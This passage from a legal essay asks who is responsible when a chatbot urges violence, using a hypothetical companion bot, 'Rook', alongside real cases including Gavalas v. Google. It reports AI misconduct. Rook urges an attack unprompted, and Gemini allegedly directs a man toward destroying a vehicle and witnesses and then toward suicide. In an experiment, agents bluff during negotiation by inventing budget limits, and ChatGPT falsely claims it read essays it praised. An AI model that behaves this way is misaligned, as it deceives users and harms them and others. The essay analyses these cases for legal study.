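Butlin and Viebahn find a further problem even when a model is speaking on someone's behalf. A proxy who reads out a script only relays it, but one who chooses the words must work out what the other person would want to say. That takes the same understanding and intentions that the model may lack, which is why it was a doubtful speaker in the first place. Rook's reply had no script, so the proxy account doesn't avoid this problem.

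The better argument for attributing the reply to a company is that the company can try to prevent such replies. The deployer can rewrite Rook's instructions or monitor conversations for violence, the developer can retrain the model, and both earn money from the app. These are good reasons to make one of them pay for the neighbor's injuries, but weaker reasons to say that either urged the attack. Similarly, a landlord who leaves a stairwell unlit is responsible for a fall without having pushed anyone.

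### The user

The user contributed weeks of complaints and the question that prompted the reply. Unlike either company, he knew how angry he was, and he could have steered the conversation elsewhere. Chatbot companies have been drawn to this line of argument. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports that Character.AI implied in litigation that its chatbot's user was responsible, while OpenAI, facing a defamation suit in Georgia, denied responsibility for its chatbot's statements. The paper adds that if the words aren't the chatbot's speech, it is unclear how they could be speech at all.

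The argument that the user is the speaker is weak for Rook's reply. The user asked what to do and did not ask to be told that he should hurt someone. The reply was also addressed to him, and incitement law concerns people who urge others, so treating him as the speaker would mean that he incited himself.

The answer changes if he asks Rook to write a menacing letter and puts it through the neighbor's door. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026) separates conversations with a chatbot from cases in which a user publishes the generated text elsewhere, because the two raise different questions about free speech. They also raise different questions about threats, because a user who reads the letter and delivers it has adopted its words, just as if he had copied them from a novel.

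### Nobody

Atkinson and colleagues argue that such output is not speech because nobody intends to communicate it. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy take a similar position. According to the online legal publication Lawfare, they say that machine output lacks "speech certainty", meaning that no human speaker knows what the output will be at the time it is generated. Rook's reply lacks speech certainty in this sense.

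If nobody is the speaker, a prosecutor would have no inciter to charge, but the neighbor could still sue a company for negligence, and so could the owner of the burned warehouse.

Rook's reply seems to have no speaker if "speaker" means a person who meant the words. The deployer comes closest because of its control. A judge who accepts this must then decide whether words that nobody meant can be a threat or an incitement.

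### Threatening and inciting as acts

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people use words to act as well as to describe. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) explains that he separated constative utterances, which are true or false, from performative ones, which succeed or fail. For example, saying "I promise to pay you back" makes a promise rather than reporting one. John Searle developed the theory in *Speech Acts* (1969) and later classified orders and requests in one group and promises in another. Rook's reply belongs with the orders because it tries to get the user to do something. A threat is closer to a promise because it concerns what the speaker will do.

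Austin also distinguished the act of uttering a sentence (locutionary), the act done in uttering it (illocutionary), and the effect achieved by it (perlocutionary). *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies this distinction to a model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. The model produces the sentence, asserts that it is true, and leads the user to rely on it. In Rook's case, the three parts are the sentence, the urging, and the user's walk next door.

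Many philosophers would reject the middle step. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites Reto Gubelmann, who argued in 2024 that language models cannot yet perform speech acts, and Zachary Rosen and Rick Dale, who wrote the same year that such models don't "do things with words." The disagreement is largely about whether a speech act requires an intention.

Paul Grice's 1957 account is the classic statement of the view that a speech act requires intention. As Williams and Bayne present it, someone who asserts something intends the hearer to believe it, to recognize that intention, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. Similarly, if I threaten you, I want you to believe I will hurt you, and to believe it partly because you see that I want you to. Williams and Bayne also mention ants whose tracks happen to spell out a sentence in the sand. The ants have asserted nothing, however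 clear the sentence looks. On an intention-based account, a model that has no intentions can't threaten or urge anyone either.

Dan Burk goes further in *Asemic Defamation, or, the Death of the AI Speaker* (2024) ("asemic" means without meaning). In *AI and Defamation*, his notes for a law course, Grimmelmann calls Burk's article the "most pungent argument" that AI outputs aren't meaningful enough to be defamatory. If Burk is right about libel, it is hard to see how an output could be meaningful enough to be a threat.

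But people understand these sentences and act on them. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain this by arguing that a chatbot's sentences get their ordinary meaning from social convention, without the chatbot intending anything. In one of their examples, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It wrote that it would judge them by reading them, then praised a "stunning piece" it had never opened. Her complaint makes sense only if the words had their usual meaning, since a meaningless string can't be false. Burk's position has trouble explaining this, although a defender could reply that Guinzburg supplied all of the meaning herself.

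Stone and Stojnić discuss what the sentence means, but they leave aside whether the chatbot means anything by it and don't assume that producing it is a speech act. On their view, Rook's reply does mean that the user should hurt his neighbor, but they don't claim that anyone has told him so.

A philosopher who wants to explain how a meaningful sentence can be a speech act without a speaker's intention has to replace that intention with something else, usually the hearer's understanding. Austin called this "uptake", which Brown explains as being heard and understood. Austin thought a speech act generally needs uptake, but a hearer-based account says that reasonable uptake is enough. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses an argument of this kind about an airport loudspeaker. According to the argument, if a gate change announcement counts as an assertion when an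 employee makes it, the same announcement should count when a computer makes it, because passengers learn the new gate either way.

The Supreme Court said in *Elonis* that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to its recipient, so American law already leans toward the hearer's understanding on that question. But the loudspeaker argument works less well for threats than for gate changes. A passenger can follow a gate change without caring what the announcer wants, but someone who hears "I'm going to kill you" from the same loudspeaker cares mostly about what the speaker wants, and will ask who is speaking.

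A person who makes a threat presents himself as intending harm, which he can do even if he is bluffing. If nobody produced the message, nobody is presenting himself that way, and the frightened recipient has made a factual mistake, like someone who takes a branch tapping on the window for a burglar. The fear is real, and preventing fear is one reason the law punishes threats, but in Austin's terms the fear is only an effect of the words.

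Inciting depends less on who is behind the words. "Incite" can mean urging someone to act or actually stirring them to it, and in the second sense it names an effect, which doesn't need an author. If a printer's error drops the word "not" from a leaflet telling a crowd not to storm a building, the leaflet may stir the crowd as well as any agitator. Similarly, the user who follows Rook's advice can correctly understand that Rook is software with no plans of its own and still be pushed to act by its reply.

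*Brandenburg* partly reflects this difference, because only its requirement that the speech be "directed to" producing violence calls for a person with an aim. A strict judge might end the analysis earlier, on the ground that advocacy is itself something a person does. The Supreme Court declined to call Hess's remark in the street advocacy, and the output of a sampling procedure is even harder to describe that way.

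Mallory's account of chatbot conversation, which Williams and Bayne criticize, suits companion apps especially well. He thinks people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe, with the chatbot as a prop. On this account, Rook urged the user to attack his neighbor only within the game, so nobody actually urged him to. This explains how the user can feel that a friend advised him although there was no friend. The effect is still real, because the neighbor is not part of the game.

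### A German court treats the output as the company's own

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam," which Google's autocomplete had suggested. An AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes from search results, appeared above the links. It began with "yes" and said that the publisher was known for dubious practices, lured people into subscriptions and often changed its name. It also linked the publisher to other companies with which, according to a sworn statement, it had no connection. The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google, and in May the Regional Court of Munich, LG München I (2026), granted most of the injunction they sought. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

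The court rejected Google's argument that it was merely displaying other people's information, and held that the overview was Google's own statement. The overview was in the AI's own words and arranged under its own headings. More importantly, it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, and the source at the top of its list was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher. The court held Google responsible because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and because only Google could influence it and its algorithms. The court also reasoned that the publisher couldn't sue the websites over claims they had never made, so people harmed by such summaries would have a gap in their protection unless Google was fully responsible for them.

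Rook's case involves both control and novelty. The user never suggested violence, no outside website supplied the reply, and only the two companies could change how Rook behaves. Having two companies complicates the argument, however. The court was able to say that "only" Google had influence, whereas Rook's deployer may be unable to retrain the model and its developer may never have seen Rook's instructions. Another difference is that a sensible average user may expect an answer on a search page to be reliable without expecting the same of a fictional friend. This matters because German courts ask whether such a user would think that a company had taken responsibility for the content.

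LG München I also avoided the problem of intent. It interpreted the overview as an unbiased and sensible audience would understand it, disregarding the speaker's subjective intention. Under the rule it applied, anyone who causes such an interference must stop it, whether or not they are at fault. This approach works well for getting a false summary taken down, but it doesn't help an American prosecutor prove incitement, because the company would still lack the required mental state.

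The judgment also weakens the common assumption that whoever is liable for words must also enjoy full free-speech protection for them. Part of the overview was opinion, which German law protects generously. The court accepted that Google could invoke freedom of opinion, but gave its interest less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it. The overview was mainly an expression of Google's business. So a court can attribute an output to a company for liability and still consider that nobody there believed it. An American court could find this approach useful, though American law has no direct equivalent of the German balancing test.

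The ruling is a preliminary injunction from a court of first instance, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

### An American court treats the agent as the user's tool

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, which concerns an action rather than a message. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. When the assistant shopped there anyway, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

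Amazon said that the assistant acts autonomously and that its actions are Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity said that any intent is the user's, because the assistant has none apart from what the user tells it to do. A trial judge sided with Amazon and issued a preliminary injunction, which the appeals court threw out.

The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the court read that word to mean a person. It wrote that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." On the available evidence, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had used this tool to enter Amazon's computers. It also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The court was concerned that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers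 guilty of helping to commit a federal crime.

The same reading of "whoever" applies easily to the federal threats statute in *Elonis*, which begins with that word, so a prosecutor who charged the model would be unlikely to succeed. A company can still be the defendant, because the definition the court cited includes corporations.

The attribution to the user applies only where the user gave the order. The shopper sent the assistant to find something on Amazon, much as Nickel's father sent his daughter for flour. If Rook's user told an AI agent to email a death threat to his neighbor, the same reasoning would make the threat his. It wouldn't make him the author of advice he never requested. In the German case, for example, the court regarded the answer as Google's even though a user had typed the search.

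Lenity would help the developer and the deployer in a criminal case, because a judge would hesitate to stretch a statute about people who make threats to cover a company that ran a chatbot. It would help them less in the neighbor's negligence suit. The Ninth Circuit expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort claims, and it left open whether a company might control an assistant closely enough for the assistant's access to count as the company's own. That question would be harder for a court if the deployer had written its character's personality and told it always to take the user's side.

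## Choosing what stands in for the missing intent

Anyone who sues or prosecutes over Rook's reply has to name a defendant and prove a state of mind. No one clearly had the state of mind that either the incitement test or the true-threat test requires. A court could look for the intent in the user or in the way the system behaves, treat the program as if it had an intent, or ask only whether the companies took reasonable care. It could also require proof of what the people who built and released the model actually wanted or knew.

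### The user's intent

The user's intent is one candidate, since the user has a mind to examine. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, rely on that intent for libel of public figures, who must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If someone designs a prompt to get defamatory material about a senator, true or not, and publishes the result, Ayres and Balkin would treat that purpose as actual malice. The same reasoning works for incitement when a user requests a speech to set off a mob.

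This approach needs no new doctrine, and it punishes someone who chose to do wrong. But it works only if the user wanted violence before the model mentioned it, and Rook's user had only asked what to do about loud music. The approach therefore misses the most worrying outputs, in which a model brings up violence when the user hadn't asked for it. A user's bad purpose also doesn't clear the company. Ayres and Balkin think designers remain responsible for foreseeable misuse, since any reasonable designer knows some users will have bad purposes.

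### Intent in the system's behavior

Courts never observe intent directly, even in people. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' mental states to them. Gervais and Nay conclude that a judge can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose if there is good reason to, without deciding whether the system really has intentions. Any liability would fall on the people behind the system.

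They propose five factors: how far the system acts on its own initiative, whether it persists toward a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behavior is to explain, and how risky the setting is. They ran two experiments to test for initiative and persistence. In one, an AI agent had to build a small web server with a login system despite missing software, wrong file permissions, and settings that became corrupt halfway through. The agent changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never switched to a different goal. In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software license 100 times. The agents always reached a deal, and they bluffed along the way by inventing budget limits.

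Zero in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent, but the agents' persistence is still striking. However, they were pursuing a goal that a person had given them. The experiments are good evidence about an agent that lies to win a negotiation after someone tells it to win. They are weaker evidence about Rook, because nobody gave Rook the goal of getting a neighbor hurt.

Rook would nevertheless do badly under the five factors. It suggested violence unprompted, its design encourages trust, nobody can fully explain the reply, and its users may be lonely or unstable. Opacity and a risky setting are sensible reasons to lighten a plaintiff's burden of proof, but they aren't evidence that anything was aiming at violence. Gervais and Nay would answer that legal intent is a tool for assigning responsibility and doesn't have to describe an inner state. That is a good answer for contracts,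 where the law protects people who rely on appearances, but the intent requirement in *Brandenburg* exists to protect people who speak rashly. Gervais and Nay reject machine guilt and expect their factors to matter more in civil suits than in prosecutions, but the difficulty remains because *Claiborne* applied *Brandenburg* to a suit for damages.

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that an intended outcome is one that gave the agent its reason to act. Under their definition, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy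 Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still want to start the fire even if something else were going to destroy it.

Suppose training has shaped Rook's model to choose replies that keep users talking. Telling the user to go next door has an expected score of 0.8, and calming him down has one of 0.6. To test whether the model intended the attack, suppose the attack will happen even if Rook calms him down. The calming reply still scores 0.6, so the model would still choose the violent one, and the attack was not its reason. If instead the user will keep talking whatever Rook says, the calming reply scores as well as the violent one. By this definition, the model intended to keep him talking, and the attack was a side effect, like the loss of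 Alice's car.

The five factors favor treating Rook's reply as intentional, but under the formal definition the model did not intend the violence. The formal definition is better at separating aims from accidents, but it is narrower than the law. Ward and colleagues note that it covers only what lawyers call direct intent and leaves out side effects that the actor is almost certain will follow. Incitement's mental state presumably includes knowledge, so a court could not acquit a system just because the violence was a side effect. The court would have to determine whether anything in the system amounted to knowing that the violence would follow, which the scores above don't show.

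A test of the whole system would not reveal it either. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-started action, persistence over time and coherence, then averaging the scores to place each system on one of five levels. They describe this as an unvalidated proposal for deciding how much human oversight a system needs, and warn that a system could game it. It may be useful for deciding oversight, but averaging is a problem for assigning guilt, because a system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level. The score also describes what a system can do in general, while a court needs to know about one reply.

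### An intent that the law ascribes

Ayres and Balkin agree that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, and propose that the law presume the programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. The people and companies who use the programs would then be responsible for them, much as employers are responsible for employees. If a chatbot tells a furious man to burn down a warehouse tonight and he does it, the fire was foreseeable, so the law would treat the program as having intended it.

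The best reason for this rule is that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a person with a machine. If Rook's deployer had hired human companions for its users, and one of them had deliberately sent a user to hurt a neighbor, the neighbor could sue for an intentional wrong. It seems perverse for the deployer to escape liability because software wrote the same words.

The presumption treats too much as intent. Ayres and Balkin point out that tort law already treats people as intending a result if they act knowing that it is certain or substantially certain. Foreseeability is a much lower standard. A driver who speeds past a school can foresee hitting a child, but we wouldn't say he intended to. In incitement cases, the presumption would also make the intent requirement nearly redundant. A prosecutor already has to show that lawless action was likely, and likely consequences are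 usually foreseeable, so proving likelihood would almost always prove intent too. Under such a rule, Hess might have lost his case over the remark about taking the street, since three justices thought it could have stirred up the crowd again.

Ayres and Balkin would not apply the presumption to Hess, because he was a person. Their proposal therefore depends on whether the reasons for protecting a careless human speaker also apply when the words come from a program.

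### Reasonable care and the fear of self-censorship

The same question arises for Ayres and Balkin's other proposal, which doesn't use the fiction. They would hold the people who design, maintain and deploy an AI system to reasonable care in cases where a human speaker would be liable only if they acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness. They work this out for libel, where designers would have to choose training material carefully, build filters, test for risks, update the system as new problems appear, and warn users, though a warning wouldn't excuse a careless design. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and another offers it to the public, each would owe a duty suited to its role.

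Reasonable care is an attractive standard because it concerns decisions that people made. In Rook's case, a jury could ask whether the deployer tested, before launch, how its instruction to take the user's side worked with angry users, what it found and what it changed. The jury could answer those questions from emails and test results, without having to infer the aims of a sampling procedure.

*Counterman* rejected this standard for criminal threats because it would lead people to censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin reply that this concern is about human liberty. Current programs, they write, "exercise neither individual autonomy nor political liberty," and a program doesn't hold back a remark for fear of a lawsuit. On this argument, there is no self-censorship to outweigh the harm to the victim.

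That is true of programs, but the defendant is a company, and companies fear lawsuits. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for the free-speech group FIRE, argues that developers facing broad liability will restrict what their models can say, starting with practical information that users value, such as which chemicals to use on a bathroom. Unlike a newspaper, which can read every sentence before printing it, a developer can't read every output, so it has to use blunt methods and may close off whole subjects. Tone cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, which shows that the pressure is real but not how much developers have cut back in response.

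The weakest step in Ayres and Balkin's argument is their answer to an objection about listeners. They say that First Amendment protection is generally the same whether it rests on the speaker's rights or the listener's. For example, someone who libels a public figure with actual malice is liable even if readers wanted to hear it. But this example assumes that the speaker had actual malice, and the hard cases are the ones in which nobody did. In those cases a mental-state requirement protects readers too, as the bookseller's case, *Smith v. California*, showed. If protection is the same on either basis, listeners should also get the benefit of that requirement.

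The objection doesn't defeat reasonable care altogether, because reasonable care can take account of what readers would lose. Judges already consider this when they decide whether a duty exists. Tone describes *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, partly because such a duty would deter people from writing about risky subjects. In a 1959 Pennsylvania case, *Yania v. Bigan*, a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a flooded trench, where he drowned. The court held that an adult can judge for himself what to do with such words. Tone thinks courts should treat most chatbot answers like a book or a stranger's advice.

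Neither case fits Rook well. The encyclopedia gave wrong information but didn't urge anyone to do anything. *Yania* is closer, but the man who drowned had listened to the advice himself, while Rook's neighbor never had a chance to judge it. The argument that adults can look after themselves is a good one when applied to users, but much weaker when applied to the people they might attack.

Nina Brown suggested in 2023 that a model could have a design defect if its design made it likely to produce libel. Margot Kaminski, in *Risky Speech Systems* (2024), a review for the online journal Jotwell, admires the idea but isn't sure it would survive the Supreme Court's requirement of a guilty mind in First Amendment cases like *Counterman*. Kaminski sees some room in that decision for a more lenient standard. If the output counts as speech, however, negligence is not enough in a prosecution for threats.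 A reasonable-care standard can then replace intent only in civil suits, and only if courts decline to extend *Counterman* to them.

### How courts have handled fault in libel

Libel cases were the first in which American courts had to decide what makes a company at fault when its model produces a false statement. Two cases have reached substantial rulings, and those rulings support different answers.

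In the first, Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT made up a claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the group. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl sat on the foundation's board, found the claim suspicious, and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI anyway, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for the company without a trial, on three independent grounds.

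One ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings and knew ChatGPT made things up, would not have taken the output as fact. Another was that Walters had no damages, which he admitted at his deposition. He had also never asked for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains.

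On the remaining ground, fault, Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent things. The court answered that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake." Otherwise a company running a language model would be liable for every error, however careful it was. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry. Since Walters hadn't shown negligence, he hadn't shown actual malice either.

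Goldman, who thought the suit was hopeless, warns against drawing broad lessons from it. He also sees a problem with measuring care by industry practice. OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard, so it will usually meet that standard, while a smaller company may not. The reasoning about known errors is still sensible, because it distinguishes knowing that a system has a failure rate from being careless about it.

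The other case involves a company that had been warned. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, learned in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. When asked, it would also give arguments for executing him, though he isn't suing over those. He complained on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee corresponded with him for a while, then wrote that she had failed to fix the problem and had resigned. In the summer of 2025 he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department. He alleges that over the next two months Google's AI made 22 false statements about him, including that he had sexually assaulted a minor and had shot a man in the leg.

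On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The parties agreed for the purposes of the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. Under the rule Adams applied, Starbuck must show that the particular people at Google responsible for the publication had that state of mind. He can't prove it by combining what different employees did and knew. Some proposals for AI are less strict. *Operational Agency* (2026), for example, treats goal-directed behavior as a proxy for a guilty mind, by analogy with cases that infer a corporation's intent from the combined conduct and knowledge of employees who aren't individually guilty.

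The letters are his best evidence. Adams thought it possible that they identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who police Google's AI, and that Google could have corrected the falsehoods but didn't. She did not decide whether any of this happened, because she hadn't seen the letters and Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a claim is possible. The law professor Eugene Volokh had likewise written on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that continuing to publish after actual notice might be enough to show actual malice.

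Starbuck also cites statements by Google's AI as evidence. He says it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams called the theory sensational but, before any evidence was in, would not rule out that the AI could understand its own design and had described it accurately. Volokh considers such statements red herrings, and he is surely right, because a system that invents criminal convictions can also invent a confession. If courts accepted these confessions as proof of a company's intent, users could create that proof by prompting the AI to confess.

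The ruling lets Starbuck gather evidence, but he has not yet proved anything. He previously sued Meta over similar statements and then dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

Notice is the most useful idea from these cases because it gives an actual person knowledge of a particular falsehood. In 2023 Volokh had proposed making developers liable on that basis, in a scheme he called "notice-and-blocking." Notice suits libel because a false claim about one person tends to recur, and a company can search for it. Calls to violence are less repetitive. If someone reports that Rook told a user to attack his neighbor, the deployer learns little about which user will get such a reply next or what it will contain. Notice would work better for threats against one named person, if a model kept producing them.

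### What the developer actually knew

Requiring a guilty mind in the developer or deployer is the option most faithful to existing law. A company that built a model to start riots would have the required purpose, but such companies will be rare, so the practical question is whether a company was reckless. Gervais and Nay suggest moving the inquiry from the moment of harm to the decision to release the system. Releasing a powerful system into a dangerous setting without adequate safeguards could count as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if nobody foresaw the particular harm.

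Consider an invented case. A company tests its chatbot and finds two clear urgings of violence per million conversations. It handles 500 million conversations a day, so it should expect about 1,000 urgings daily:

500,000,000 × 2 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000

If the rate is right and the conversations are independent, the number will fall between about 940 and 1,060 on most days, and the chance of a day with none is practically zero. If the company tested only a million conversations and found two, the estimate is much rougher, and anything from about 120 to 3,600 a day is plausible. Either way, the company knows that its product will urge some people to commit violence today, and that the chance of this in any one conversation is one in 500,000.

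A prosecutor would rely on the total number of urgings. She could argue that a company practically certain of 1,000 a day cannot, without absurdity, claim to have disregarded no serious risk just because it spread them over enough conversations. The company would focus on the single conversation and argue that, like someone delivering a sealed envelope, it did not know what this one contained and had no reason to suspect it. Similarly, a highway department can predict roughly how many people will die on its roads this year without being reckless toward each driver.

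The company has the better argument about the single conversation. *Walters* supports it, since a known error rate wasn't enough there even for negligence. The prosecutor's argument would also leave a company that tests its model worse off than one that doesn't. Willful blindness, the doctrine that treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as knowledge, reduces this problem, and Gervais and Nay would apply it to developers who decline to run feasible tests. But it requires proof that the company suspected what it would find.

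The total matters more in judging whether the release was justifiable. Suppose a filter would stop 900 of the 1,000 urgings but would also block one harmless conversation in 10,000. About 50,000 people a day would lose a lawful answer, more than 50 for every urging stopped, and a company could reasonably hesitate to install the filter. If a better filter blocked only one harmless conversation in a million, or about 500 a day, refusing to install it would be much harder to defend. A jury could call that refusal reckless. But the recklessness would be in running the service, and the offense of making a threat concerns a particular message, so punishing it as such would probably take a new statute.

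Tone would object that failing to do enough is not the same as doing wrong. When families of terrorism victims sued Twitter for helping terrorists who used its site, the Supreme Court rejected their claims because they rested more on "passive nonfeasance" than on misconduct. The comparison is too favorable to developers, since a chatbot company's own product writes the messages, while Twitter carried messages that terrorists had written. But it shows why a large number of bad outputs can't by itself turn a developer's failure to prevent them into an intent to produce them.

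Recklessness toward a particular conversation becomes plausible once the deployer knows more precisely where the risk lies. Suppose 400 of the daily urgings come from Rook, which has only two million conversations a day. Rook's rate is then one in 5,000, a hundred times the average, and the deployer could easily withdraw or rewrite that character. Now suppose the deployer's monitoring system flags our user, an employee reads that he has been talking about hurting his neighbor and that Rook has begun to agree, and the employee leaves the chat running. If Rook then writes a threat to the neighbor and sends it, the employee consciously took that risk with that conversation. If Rook instead urges the user to attack the neighbor, recklessness is not enough, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the employee wanted the violence or was practically certain it would follow.

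## Testing an output for incitement

Even if a court finds someone with the required intent or accepts a substitute for it, an incitement case also requires words directed to lawless action that is both imminent and likely. Whether a chatbot's output meets that test depends on what it wrote, to whom, and when. The allegations in a recent lawsuit against Google are detailed enough to apply the test to.

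### *Gavalas v. Google*

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, worked in his father's debt relief business and was going through a divorce. In August 2025 he began using Gemini, Google's chatbot, for shopping, travel plans and help with writing. He died by suicide on October 2. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California on March 4, 2026. The account below of Jonathan's conversations with Gemini comes from the complaint, which his father has not yet had to prove.

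According to the family, Gemini's tone changed after Jonathan started using its voice mode. It called him its husband and its king, and it adopted a persona that he "had never requested or initiated," according to the complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). But Jonathan did play some part in the romance. He had asked about upgrading his subscription for "true AI companionship" and named the chatbot Xia, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*. When he asked whether they were role-playing, Gemini allegedly called his doubt a "classic dissociation response." By late September it was telling him that federal agents were tracking him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

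The family says that on September 29, Gemini sent him to a real storage center near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, which would become Gemini's body. The robot did not exist. Gemini told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and, in a message that TIME (2026) quotes, "ensure the complete destruction of the transport vehicle and… witnesses." He drove for more than 90 minutes, wearing tactical gear and carrying kitchen knives. When he arrived, according to the Miami Herald, Gemini told him, "Welcome to Miami, my King. It is time to begin."

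No truck came, and Gemini allegedly called off the mission, citing government surveillance, and sent him back to the storage center on October 1. The family says it also coached him toward suicide, and he died the next day.

Wallman reports in *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide* that a Google spokesperson described the exchanges as fantasy role-playing. The company said Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times. It added that its models generally do well in such conversations, "but unfortunately AI models are not perfect." O'Brien (2026) reports in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that this is what you say when you give someone the wrong recipe for kung pao chicken.

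Google moved to dismiss the suit in May 2026. The latest reported step is its July reply brief supporting that motion.

ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide* lists claims of faulty design, negligence and wrongful death. Despite the headline, none of these ordinarily requires a plaintiff to prove incitement. The judge may have to consider incitement anyway, because earlier courts did so in negligence cases over songs, films and magazines.

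### Why a negligence suit may depend on incitement

In 1974 NBC broadcast *Born Innocent*, a television film in which girls in a reform school sexually assault another girl. A few days later, a group of minors attacked a nine-year-old on a San Francisco beach in a similar way. She sued the network for negligence in *Olivia N. v. NBC*. Her lawyer conceded that the film had not urged anyone to copy the scene, and in 1981 a California appeals court held that her claim failed for that reason. The court reasoned that broadcasters would drop lawful programs out of caution if they had to pay whenever a viewer imitated something on the screen.

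*Herceg v. Hustler* concerned a 14-year-old boy who died attempting a dangerous sexual practice that a magazine had described. The article repeatedly told readers not to try it. The trial judge dismissed the negligence and product claims, and a jury found the magazine liable for incitement, the only remaining theory. A federal appeals court reversed in 1987 because the article described the practice without advocating it. The judges noted that incitement law grew out of concern about crowds, and they left open whether something a person reads alone could ever qualify.

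In *Garcia*, Character Technologies relied on *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the Ozzy Osbourne case. John McCollum, who was 19, killed himself after listening for hours to Osbourne's records, one of which includes the song "Suicide Solution." A California appeals court required his parents to show that Osbourne had meant to bring about the imminent suicide of listeners and that the music was likely to do so, and they could show neither. The court thought no rational person would mistake song lyrics for literal commands.

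To reach that result, the court had to distinguish *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). In that case, a Los Angeles radio station had offered cash to listeners who caught up with a disc jockey as he drove around the city, and it kept announcing where he was. Two teenagers racing to reach him killed another driver by forcing his car off the road. The California Supreme Court upheld a negligence verdict against the station without asking whether the broadcasts met the incitement test. The *McCollum* court said Osbourne's position was different because he had made his recordings years earlier, with "no dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners."

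Gemini allegedly did what the court found missing when it replied to one man, responded to a photograph he sent of a license plate, and told him to begin once he had reached the place. *When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) draws a similar contrast between a chatbot and a printed manual for contract killers, which could not adapt to its reader's needs and personality. Google makes a version of this point in its own defense, arguing that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). Dynamic outputs are a fair reason not to treat Gemini like an ordinary product, but they also make it less like Osbourne's record.

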